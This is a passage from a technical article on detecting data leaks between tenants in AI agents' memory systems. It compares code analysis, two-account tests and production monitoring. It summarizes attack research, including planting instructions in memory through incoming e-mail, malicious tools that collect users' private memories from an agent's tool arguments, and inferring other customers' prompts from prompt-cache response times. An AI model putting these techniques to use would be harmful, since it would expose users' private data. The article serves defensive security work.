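The paper summarises this as a 100% reduction in leakage under basic attacks and 91% under stress. But the 91% is for all attack types combined in one application, network monitoring, where the attack success rates added up to 81.9% before the process and 7.4% after. For stress attacks alone, the rate fell from 58.4% to 7.4%, a reduction of 87%.

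The zeros partly reflect the procedure, because the pipeline patches until its own attacks fail, and the final test used the same kinds of attack. Results were mixed on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Patched agents resisted 74.1% of attacks, compared with 66.7% for the benchmark's built-in defence. They completed 72.2% of their tasks while under attack, up from 37.0%. In tests involving Slack, a workplace chat service, resistance fell from 100% to 80%.

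The researchers removed one stage at a time to see what each contributed. The figures below appear to be sums over the attack types (for the HR assistant, 6.5 + 22.2 + 51.0 = 79.7), so they aren't shares of all attacks, but they can be compared with each other.

| Application | No patches | No scan | No testing | Full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-mail responder | 50.3 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
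| HR assistant | 79.7 | 29.7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Candidate hiring | 38.1 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 0 |

Without the scan, the pipeline applied every kind of patch everywhere, which removed more than half of the leakage. Using the scan to direct the patches removed most of the rest, so the scan must have found some of the paths that leaked data. The scan also reduced the harm to ordinary work. The HR assistant completed all of its normal tasks before patching, 76.9% after patching with the scan, and 64.2% after patching without it.

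The researchers didn't compare the scan's reports with a list of known leakage paths, so these results don't measure its recall. They also don't say how many reports were false alarms. A team that ran only the scan and got a clean result would have no published figure for how often the scan misses leaks.

The attacks on the HR assistant come closest to a tenant isolation failure, because they revealed one employee's leave balance and bonus to another. Plain requests for protected data never worked, even before patching. Since the application had no strong authorization check, the model's own refusals probably stopped them. A database query limited to the logged-in employee, as in Version 3 of the memory service, would protect the records however the attacker phrased the request. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that applications with several users need stronger authorization and isolation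 than their pipeline enforces.

### Untrusted text on its way into memory

The same tracing works in the other direction, with outside text as the source and a memory write as the sink. Suppose Alder's agent reads incoming e-mail and saves what it learns about the sender:

```python
def save_preference(session, text):
    store.put(session.tenant_id, text)

def handle_email(session, email):
    found = model.invoke("List preferences: " + email.body)
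    save_preference(session, found)
```

Anyone can try to plant a false preference by sending Alder an e-mail. This code would pass a tenant isolation check because the tenant identifier comes from the session and is correct.

Agent Audit found nearly all the flaws in its own benchmark and raised only six false alarms. However, only 2 of its 57 rules cover memory poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues don't include memory writes among the sinks they list for taint tracking, which are operations such as `eval()`, shell commands and database queries.

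Agent Audit follows data within one function only, so adding `store.put` as a sink wouldn't be enough to connect the e-mail in `handle_email` to the write in `save_preference`. It could still report `save_preference`, because it treats every function parameter as untrusted, but it would do so even if every caller passed fixed text.

Agent Audit's scoring would also need to change. A finding inside a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90. If the code contains a recognised safeguard, Agent Audit multiplies this by 0.20, and it hides findings below 0.30. One recognised safeguard is `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type. That makes sense before a calculation, because a number can't contain a command. Before a memory write, checking that a value is a string would cut the score to 0.18 and hide the finding, even though a planted instruction would pass the check.

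Aegis Inspect is built for this case. Its author describes it in *Mapping OWASP ASI06 (memory poisoning) flows in a LangGraph email agent*, a post on LangChain's forum. The tool looks for memory writes such as `store.put` and follows untrusted text, including the model's replies, to them across functions and files. In a public e-mail assistant, it found that preferences extracted by a model were saved to long-term memory without screening, much as in the code above. It rated that finding critical and reported four less serious ones.

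The author calls the analyser heuristic and not yet benchmarked, and the post doesn't describe an attack that used the path. The analyser distrusts every model reply, so it may flag most of the memory writes in the many agents that store facts or summaries written by a model. Its report would then be more useful as a list of places to review than as a list of flaws. The suggested fix calls a function from the author's own package that screens each text at run time.

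A tracer also has to know how the agent framework connects functions. In LangGraph, one function can read an e-mail and another can save a preference without either calling the other, because the framework passes the data between them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a static tool that models such links for eight frameworks to find agents that may loop forever. Manual review confirmed 68 of the tool's 74 reports. This suggests that a static tool can recover the links, but nobody has shown how many leakage paths it would find with them.

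Data is also hard to trace through the memory store, because one function may write a memory in March and another may read it in May, with no call between them. A static tool can connect the two only by assuming that any search of a collection may return anything written to it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which can be more specific because it audits recorded behaviour and keeps a persistent graph of where data came from. Files need to be traced in the same way as the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed goals to later agents through shared files.

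### Private memories in tool arguments

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that correctly separated each user's memories, so no user could search another's. The agents could also call an outside tool, and the researchers acted as the malicious developer who ran it. They filled the memory with medical conversations and counted how many records appeared in the arguments the agents sent to the tool.

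The tool received 80.0% of the records when there was no limit on how often users' requests triggered it, and 47.0% when 20 requests did. In tests on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory, it received between 29.5% and 67.5%, depending on the platform and the attack setup.

Telling the agent not to transmit private data reduced the 80.0% to 32.5%, while using a second model to screen the tool's responses reduced the 80.0% to 54.0%. These figures measure what a determined attacker can get once an agent uses the attacker's tool. They don't measure how often such tools exist, but they are still strong evidence that per-user isolation doesn't keep memories inside the system.

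Agents also send too much when nobody attacks them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define over-exposed data as whatever the agent took from a source and sent to a third party, minus what the user meant to send and what the task needed:

over-exposed = sent ∖ (intended ∪ needed)

Suppose the agent sends {Dana Reeve, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds} to the courier search. The employee didn't ask it to send anything in particular, and the search requires only {Leeds}, so the over-exposed data is {Dana Reeve, 14 Mill Lane}.

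AgentRaft first reads the agent's tools without running them. It pairs tools whose output type fits another's input, then uses a language model to pick out the pairs that make sense, such as reading a file and e-mailing its contents. This produces a graph of possible paths. AgentRaft then writes a request for each path, runs the agent and examines what it sends. In 2,337 such tests on five existing agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, the agent sent too much data in 759 (32.48%).

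Only the second stage could produce that number. A static tool that reported all 2,337 paths would have been right about a third of the time, and it couldn't have said which third. It can still draw up the list. In pseudocode:

```text
rule: memory-and-outside-tool
report   any agent that can read memory and call a tool that sends data out
urgent   if the tool accepts free text
```

The rule would report Alder's courier agent, but also many harmless ones, since memory and outside tools make agents useful. The parameter's type helps rank the reports. A free-text query can hold Dana's whole address, while a single call with a parameter limited to a list of cities can reveal that Dana lives in Leeds but not on which street.

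The code can't show which memories a future question will retrieve, which of them the model will copy into a tool call, or what the tool's owner will do with them. Gao and colleagues point out that a developer can change a tool's behaviour on the server after deployment without any change to the agent. A tool that handled data honestly when it was inspected may therefore stop doing so later.

They recommend sorting memories by sensitivity and limiting which ones each tool may receive, with enforcement outside the language model. A developer can do something similar in code that a static tool is able to check:

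```python
def find_courier(session, speed: Literal["same day", "next day"]):
    area = postcode_area(customer_address(session))
    return web_search(f"{speed} courier {area}")
```

If this is the agent's only route to the search engine and the program accepts only two values of `speed`, the model chooses between those values and ordinary code supplies the rest. A static tool can now trace the address to the search without having to predict the model's behavior. The label rule still marks `area` as personal data, because it comes from the address. Someone has to configure the tool to treat `postcode_area` as removing the sensitive part, and the tool's report is reliable only if that function does so.

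### Printed output and messages between agents

A developer who adds `print(memories)` while debugging creates another path for private data. In an ordinary program, the text goes to a terminal or a log file. But agent frameworks often capture printed output and add it to the model's context, and the model may repeat it when answering a later question.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, for leaked passwords and keys. Static analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 520 of them (16%) after running them and reviewing the results. In skills that were careless rather than malicious, debug printing accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%).

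*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a static rule, a query for printed secrets that flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of them, something near the print statement looked like a credential, but only 22 of those (5.1%) printed a real one. The query couldn't distinguish a secret from a server name, a file path or a partly hidden key.

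Neither study looked at memories. A rule that flags printed memories could start from the value that `search_memories` returns instead of relying on a variable's name or a string's format. It would still flag a line that prints only the number of memories found, unless someone configured it to treat counts as safe.

Agents in a team also pass private data to each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested 1,000 scenarios with older models such as GPT-4o and looked for sensitive fields that the task didn't require. These fields appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three contained such data in 68.9% of runs. Checking only final answers would therefore miss about 61% of the runs with a violation. The paper says it would miss 41.7% of violations, but that number is the difference between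 68.9% and 27.2%, so it is a share of all runs.

Much of this data never left the system, but the researchers counted it because they apply a strict rule that each agent should receive only what it needs. An inspector's map of leakage paths must therefore include the messages and memory that agents share. One agent may read Dana's address and pass it to a second agent that has no access to memory but can search the web. The `memory-and-outside-tool` rule would miss that path because it examines one agent at a time.

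### Summaries that mix tenants

Some agents condense old memories into shared notes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent is allowed to read the playbook because it belongs to the whole group, and its summary reveals the scientist's unpublished work.

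*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that a shared write should keep or narrow the data's audience, never silently widen it. The label rule can express this if each label is a set of tenants. A summary of one memory from Alder and one from Birch gets the label {Alder} ∪ {Birch} = {Alder, Birch}. It may be read only by someone entitled to both tenants' data, such as the consultant who works for both firms. A nightly job that saves this summary for everyone breaks the rule by widening its audience.

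The program has to attach the label itself, because the summary's text may no longer show where the information came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested attacks in which a summary drops its untrusted source but still sounds authoritative. In one setting this happened 99.0% of the time, although only 8.3% of the attacks achieved their final aim. Filtering memories by source after summarization failed because the source was already missing.

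For most products, the simplest design is to summarise each tenant separately:

```python
for tenant in tenants:
    memories = all_memories(tenant)
    summary = model.invoke(SUMMARISE + str(memories))
    store.put(tenant, summary)
```

Here a static tool can confirm that the same `tenant` value selects the memories and labels the summary. It doesn't need to analyze the model's output, because even a summary that repeats every memory word for word stays with the tenant the memories came from. If a developer moves the `model.invoke` line outside the loop and passes the model all the memories at once, the tool can report the change before the job runs.

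## What only a running system shows

On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, their multi-tenant memory service, while customers could use it. Their test program, ArgusFleet, sent requests to the service and compared each answer with what the caller was entitled to see. The group built both the service and the test, so this was not an independent audit, though they published the flaws they found.

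### Secrets inside one tenant

The team set up one tenant with four groups of six agents. In each group, one agent stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself. All 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets, which makes 192 probes. Six agents were entitled to each group secret and one to each private secret, so 4 × (6 + 1) = 28 probes should have succeeded and 164 should have failed.

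| Route | Forbidden secrets returned | Permitted secrets missed | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch by identifier, with a key for the whole tenant | 164 of 164 (100%) | 0 of 28 | Expected, because this key may read everything in the tenant |
| Search, with a filter for the caller's group | 72 of 164 (43.9%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | The filter worked only in part |

The 100% figure doesn't reveal a flaw by itself. To test whether MemClaw enforced limits between agents, the team created keys for individual agents. An agent at trust level 1 may write to its own group's memory, and an agent at level 2 may also read other groups' memories. After the team confirmed that the server recognised each agent's identity, a level 1 agent requested a memory from another group, and the server returned it. The function that handled the request had compared only the tenants and ignored the agent's identity.

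MemClaw's developers fixed the function the next day. In a new round of 96 fetches, agents at level 1 got none of 36 memories from other groups, and agents at level 2 got all 36 they were entitled to. With only 36 attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%. The new round didn't test search.

The paper reports that tenant isolation held throughout, because the server rejects requests for another tenant before they reach the functions that read memory. But every probe came from a single tenant, so none tested this check. The paper lists cross-tenant testing as future work.

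The search leak is harder to explain. The team attributes it to the way search combines the group filter with ranking by similarity, but a working filter would remove a forbidden memory whatever its rank. In a separate test, agents from other groups ran 80 searches for newly stored facts and found none. The number of leaks, 72, equals the number of probes in which agents from other groups looked for one kind of secret (18 agents × 4 secrets). The filter may therefore have failed for one kind and worked for the other, though the match could be a coincidence.

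A careful reader of the code could probably have found the flaw in fetching. The fetch function compared only tenants, while the neighbouring search function also filtered by group, and the trust levels were documented. The team confirmed the cause by reading the fetch function. Before the probe, however, they had guessed that the tenant-wide key was to blame and that using agents' own keys would close the gap. Reading the login code would have supported this wrong guess, because that code identified the agent correctly. The search leak would have been much harder to find by reading, since the filter was there and often worked.

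### The two-account test

A tester can check for leaks between tenants with two accounts and a string that occurs nowhere else. In simplified Python:

```python
marker = "heron-58213"
saved = birch.store(f"The {marker} contract renews in March")
assert marker in birch.search(f"{marker} contract")    # is it there?

for route in routes:             # search, fetch, list, export, chat
    reply = alder.call(route, text=f"{marker} contract", id=saved.id)
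    assert marker not in reply
```

The tester first logs in as Birch and stores a memory that contains the string. Birch then searches for it, because a clean result doesn't show isolation if the memory was never stored. In one MemClaw experiment with deliberately similar texts, the server rejected 206 of 400 writes, mostly as duplicates. In another, 3 of 120 searches by authorized agents failed to find a stored fact, apparently because other memories ranked higher.

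The tester then logs in as Alder and tries every route that reads memory, using Birch's own words and the identifier of Birch's memory. If the string appears in any reply, the memory has leaked. Checking what the store returns is better than checking the agent's answer, because a model may paraphrase the memory and drop the string. As Alder, the tester should also try to change and delete the memory, then log in as Birch to check that it is intact. Finally, the tester repeats the test with the accounts swapped.

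Version 1 of the memory service fails this test at the first search, and Version 4 fails when Alder fetches Birch's memory by identifier. Version 2 passes unless the tester also puts Birch's tenant identifier into Alder's request. If the language model supplies the identifier, the tester has to ask for Birch's data in several ways, because the model may supply Birch's identifier on one attempt but not on another. The test also catches code that omits the namespace from both writes and reads.

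Barach (2026), in *AuthProbe*, describes an open-source tool that automates part of this. AuthProbe reads a service's OpenAPI document, a machine-readable list of its routes, and looks for pairs in which one route lists records and another fetches a single record. It lists the records of each account and then tries to fetch them with the other account. For account *a* and a record *o* that isn't in *a*'s own list, it reports a leak if the response *r* meets three conditions:

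leak(*a*, *o*) = success(*r*) ∧ record(*r*) ∧ id(*r*) = id(*o*)

Comparing identifiers avoids false alarms from services that report success but return only an error message.

Barach tested AuthProbe on a service with a planted flaw, modelled on one in the recruitment chatbot McHire. In 2025, two researchers found that they could read other McHire applicants' chat transcripts by changing a number in the request. With three records per account, AuthProbe reported seven serious findings. Six were reads of the other account's records, and one was a successful guess at neighbouring numbers. It also reported a medium-severity finding because the identifiers were predictable. It reported nothing on a repaired version of the service. A full scan with 50 records per account took 114 milliseconds. Barach wrote both services, so the results confirm that the method works but don't show how many flaws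 it would find elsewhere.

AuthProbe would catch Version 4's fetch if the service also had a route that lists memories. It would skip Version 1's search, because a search isn't a fetch by identifier. Barach notes that AuthProbe also misses records that appear in no list, routes that change data, and replies that don't repeat the identifier. It treats every record in Alder's list as one that Alder may read, so if a faulty list contained everyone's memories, AuthProbe would miss the leak. A planted string avoids this problem because the tester knows who stored it.

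The test covers only the routes, roles and settings that someone tries. It also needs two accounts that the service treats as different. *memorywire* (2026) describes a memory tool whose functions for approving, rejecting and merging memories check both the memory's identifier and the agent it belongs to. But all human operators share one login token, so a tester has no second operator account to try. Someone reading the code can still see that nothing separates the operators.

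### Planted strings and alarms in production

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting unique strings in a live service as well. A monitor scans the service's answers and raises an alarm if one tenant's string appears in an answer to another tenant. The paper argues for such monitoring with invented examples and doesn't measure how well it works.

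A planted string reveals a leak only if the leak includes the memory that contains it. Suppose Birch has 1,000 memories, one of them planted, and each leak exposes five at random. Each leak then has a 0.5% chance of setting off the alarm, and it takes about 140 leaks to have an even chance of detecting one. With 20 planted memories, it takes about seven. Real searches aren't random, so a tester can improve the odds by writing planted memories that resemble common questions. Putting the string in a metadata field, as ArgusFleet did, keeps it out of Birch's own answers, but the monitor must then check what the store returns.

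For each request, the service can compare the caller's tenant with the tenant label on every memory it is about to return, not just the planted ones. If it can do this before replying, it may as well refuse the request when the tenants don't match instead of raising an alarm. The comparison would miss one of Alder's memories that was labeled as Birch's.

Detecting forbidden access is harder for monitors that see only network traffic. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) describes one that learns from past requests which user may do what with which record. On 64,400 artificial requests, it caught every forbidden access but flagged 33.65% of the legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand were an attack, its operators would get about 336 false alarms for each real attack.

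### Screening what goes in and out of memory

Other runtime tools inspect the text itself. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory store and checks every read and write. It looks for passwords, personal data, planted instructions, changes to protected entries, and unusually large entries. Depending on the team's policy, it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the text. It can also restore an earlier copy of the memory.

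In the project's own benchmark, the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless texts. With so few harmless texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. Two of the missed attacks were access tokens slightly too long for the pattern to match, and the third was an entry just below the size limit. The median check took 59 microseconds, which is fast enough to screen every memory.

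This kind of screening runs when memories are written or read, so it helps against planted memories but does little for tenant isolation. If a faulty search returns "Alder's contract renews in March" to Birch, the sentence has no password, instruction or unusual length to detect. None of the detectors Help Net Security describes compares the memory's tenant with the caller's.

### Causes that the source code rarely settles

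Some leaks depend on data or conditions that exist only once a service is running. One is a store that holds records from before the company had several tenants. These records have no tenant label, so an ordinary filter hides them from their owner. A developer might fix the complaint like this:

```python
filter = {"any": [{"tenant": user.tenant_id},
                  {"tenant": None}]}
```

If Alder was the first customer, the unlabelled memories are Alder's, and now Birch can read them. A static tool can flag the second condition but can't show whether any unlabelled records exist. The two-account test also misses the leak unless it searches for old records, because the memories it plants have labels. Counting the unlabelled records in the live store shows whether there are any. Arceo and Narsing's leak-free result doesn't apply to such a store, because it depends on correct labels.

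A check can also run without doing anything. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, found ten mechanisms in their own memory system that they had built and connected correctly but that had no effect, or none that anyone could observe. One was meant to make the system forget untrusted memories sooner. It first tested whether a table had a certain column. The column was in a neighbouring table, where 4,340 rows had a value for it, so the test always failed and the mechanism silently did nothing. This one had nothing to do with tenants, but a tenant filter could fail in the same way:

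```python
if "tenant" in store.fields():
    options["filter"] = {"tenant": user.tenant_id}
```

Code that filters by tenant only when the store has a tenant field will search every tenant's data on a store without one, and it will raise no error. A rule for conditional filters could flag this code, but only the running store shows whether the field exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues design their tests to fail if the mechanism being tested does nothing. For tenant isolation, that means running the two-account test once on a copy with the filter removed, where a working test should fail.

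Deployed settings can also differ from the files, but a static tool can flag this possibility only if a file leaves a value to be filled in later.

Caches give it more to work with. Many agents save answers to avoid paying for the same model call twice:

```python
key = hash(question)
if key not in cache:
    cache[key] = answer(session, question)
return cache[key]
```

If the cache key omits the tenant and Alder and Birch both ask "When does our contract renew?", whoever asks second gets the other's answer, even if the search is filtered correctly. A static tool can report this code because it caches an answer that depends on `session` under a key that doesn't. Adding the tenant to the key fixes the leak between tenants, but if Alder shares a memory with Birch and later withdraws permission, Birch may keep getting the old answer until the cache entry expires. The code may show how long entries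 last, but not which ones are out of date.

Leaks from state left in a worker process are more erratic. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that fails and restarts on another worker, which hasn't cleared its notes from an earlier session. The agent then mixes one customer's notes into another's task. A static tool can flag a possible leak when request code writes to a global variable, though many global variables are harmless. A test may miss the leak because Alder's request has to reach the worker that served Birch while the notes are still there. With eight workers and requests distributed at random, one attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching that worker, and 20 attempts have a 93% chance of reaching it at least once.

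### Guessing prompts from response times

A server that runs a language model often keeps its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so it can respond faster to other prompts that start the same way. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker may be able to recover the text by extending the guess a little at a time.

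Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for prompt caches shared between customers. One account sent a random 5,000-token prompt, and another sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for new random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

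A company can undo a provider's separation by putting a shared account in front of it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, between November and December 2025. It found no sharing of cached text between two accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but found sharing at all three providers when the accounts went through OpenRouter with its default settings. Groq reported cached text for every request that started like another customer's prompt, and OpenAI did so for 4.8%. The OpenAI figure is far below the study's 50% threshold for a positive result, but random prompts of this length wouldn't match by accident. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

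The same reasoning applies to a company that serves Alder and Birch through one provider account. The provider sees one customer, so even a per-customer cache covers both tenants. Suppose the agent's prompts begin with fixed instructions followed by the retrieved memories. A Birch user could store a guess, such as "Alder's contract renews in March", in Birch's memories and ask a question that retrieves it. If a recent Alder prompt had the same sentence right after the instructions, the response might come slightly faster. One short sentence would barely change the timing, so the attack looks possible but difficult. Neither study tested agents with memory.

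How well such attacks work depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026). Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the effect of load on a server that other people were using. Without added load, the cached prompt in a pair was faster 79% of the time. This fell to 63% when two programs sent extra requests. Guessing would give 50%. If an attacker could repeat the measurement nine times independently and take the majority, those figures would rise to about 98% and 80%. Extra load therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. A timing test may exaggerate the danger if the test system is quiet, or miss it if the system is busy and the test is short.

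*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces these attacks to a cause visible in source code: the server computes the cache key from the text alone, without the sender's identity. This is the same mistake as `hash(question)`, but in the model server, which the agent's developers usually neither write nor scan. A separate cache for each user removes the timing leak between users, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, but the server must then process shared instructions again for each user.

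A static tool that reads only the agent's code can still report that all tenants' requests use one provider key. It shouldn't treat a setting such as OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` as proof of separation. Fahey points out that this setting only influences which server handles a request, so two tenants with different `prompt_cache_key` values may still share a cache.

### Which method finds which flaw

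The entries below are judgements based on how each method works, not measured detection rates.

| Flaw | Configuration checks | Code analysis | Tests before release | Production monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search without a tenant filter | Helpful if the store can require a tenant, since one setting then rules out the flaw | Strong, because the call lacks a visible argument | Strong, because Alder's search returns Birch's string | Strong if it compares labels, because the returned memories carry Birch's |
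| Tenant taken from the request or the model | Weak, because the store accepts any valid tenant | Strong if it traces the value to its origin | Works only if the tester supplies the other tenant's identifier | Strong if it compares labels with the login |
| Unguarded fetch by identifier | Helpful where database rules would block the fetch anyway | Fair, because it must infer that the record is private | Strong if the tester tries the other tenant's identifier | Strong if the comparison covers this route too |
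| Database open to the network | Strong, because the files name ports and keys | Weak, because an attacker bypasses the code | Works only if the test system has the same network settings | Fair, because the database's logs can show unfamiliar clients |
| Memories in a tool's arguments | Weak, because the files list tools but not what they receive | Fair, because it finds possible paths but can't predict the model | Fair, because results depend on the questions asked | Fair, because planted strings show up only if the model copies them |
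| Old records without labels | Weak, because the files describe fields, not contents | Can only suspect it, from a branch for missing labels | Weak, because new test records have labels | Strong, because a query can count unlabelled records |
| Cache key without the tenant | Helps only if a file defines the key | Strong, because the code shows what goes into the key | Strong if both accounts ask the same question | Strong if entries record who created them |
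| State left in a worker | Weak, because the files don't show what a process retains | Fair, because global variables are visible but often harmless | Unreliable, because both requests must reach one worker | Fair, because a planted string may eventually turn up |
| Timing of a shared model cache | Fair, because the files may show a shared provider key | Weak, because the cache is in other software | Works with hundreds of timed requests | Weak, because the attacker's requests look normal |

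### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a team believes there is a 30% chance that its agent has an access-control flaw. It runs a scanner that finds 19 of 30 flaws, which is ABSENTIA's recall on known flaws in web applications, and assumes that the scanner falsely flags 20% of sound programs. The scanner reports nothing. Of 100 such programs, 30 would have a flaw and 70 wouldn't:

| | Scanner reports a flaw | Scanner reports nothing | Total |
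| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed programs | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Sound programs | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The clean result puts the team among the 67 programs in the middle column, of which 11 have a flaw:

P(flaw | clean) = (0.30 × 11/30) / (0.30 × 11/30 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.11 / 0.67 ≈ 16%

So the scan roughly halves the risk, but the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A team that begins at 10% ends at about 5%, while one that begins at 60% ends at 41%. For the original team, the result falls from 22% to 11% as recall rises from 46% to 78%, its plausible range. The recall estimate comes from web applications, so it may be too high for searches in a vector store.

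The 20% is the weakest assumption. ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per project, so hardly any real program would get a clean result. The calculation makes more sense for a narrow question, such as whether one tenant can read another's memories, once someone has reviewed and dismissed the relevant reports. Any report the reviewer wrongly dismisses then counts as a scanner error.

A second, different check helps more than repeating the first. Suppose the team also runs a two-account test that would catch 80% of the remaining flaws and never raises a false alarm. If that test also finds nothing, the risk falls from 16% to about 4%. This assumes that the flaws the scanner missed are no harder to find by testing than other flaws. That is too optimistic for flaws such as the timing leak, which both methods would probably miss.

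AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* likewise recommends reviewing designs and code, then scanning the running application. AWS sells a product that does all three, but the advice is consistent with the arithmetic.

### Code that tests rarely run

Static analysis has an advantage of its own, because it examines code whether or not anybody runs it. Suppose a developer adds a backup for times when the vector store is slow:

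```python
def recall(session, text):
    try:
        return search_memories(session, text)
    except Timeout:
        return backup.search(text)
```

The backup search has no tenant filter, but it runs only when the main store doesn't respond in time. A two-account test passes while the main store is responding, so it would probably pass every day for months. The leak appears during an outage, when the engineers are busy with other problems. A pattern rule for unfiltered searches flags the backup search on the day the developer writes it.

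Other code is just as hard to reach from outside. The Stigmem-node job that expired every tenant's facts ran in the background, and a tester who tried only the routes that return memories would never have started it. Export functions may run once a year. An administrator's repair tool may have no entry in the OpenAPI document, in which case AuthProbe wouldn't find it. Testing a deletion also puts data at risk if the isolation is broken, whereas reading its code doesn't.

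Static analysis can also cover every value of an input at once. A test with Alder and Birch tries only two tenant names, neither of which contains punctuation. Code that removes punctuation from names before building a namespace would pass that test but still put `north-star` and `northstar` in the same partition. A person or tool reading the function can see that two different names may produce the same namespace, without knowing which names customers will use.
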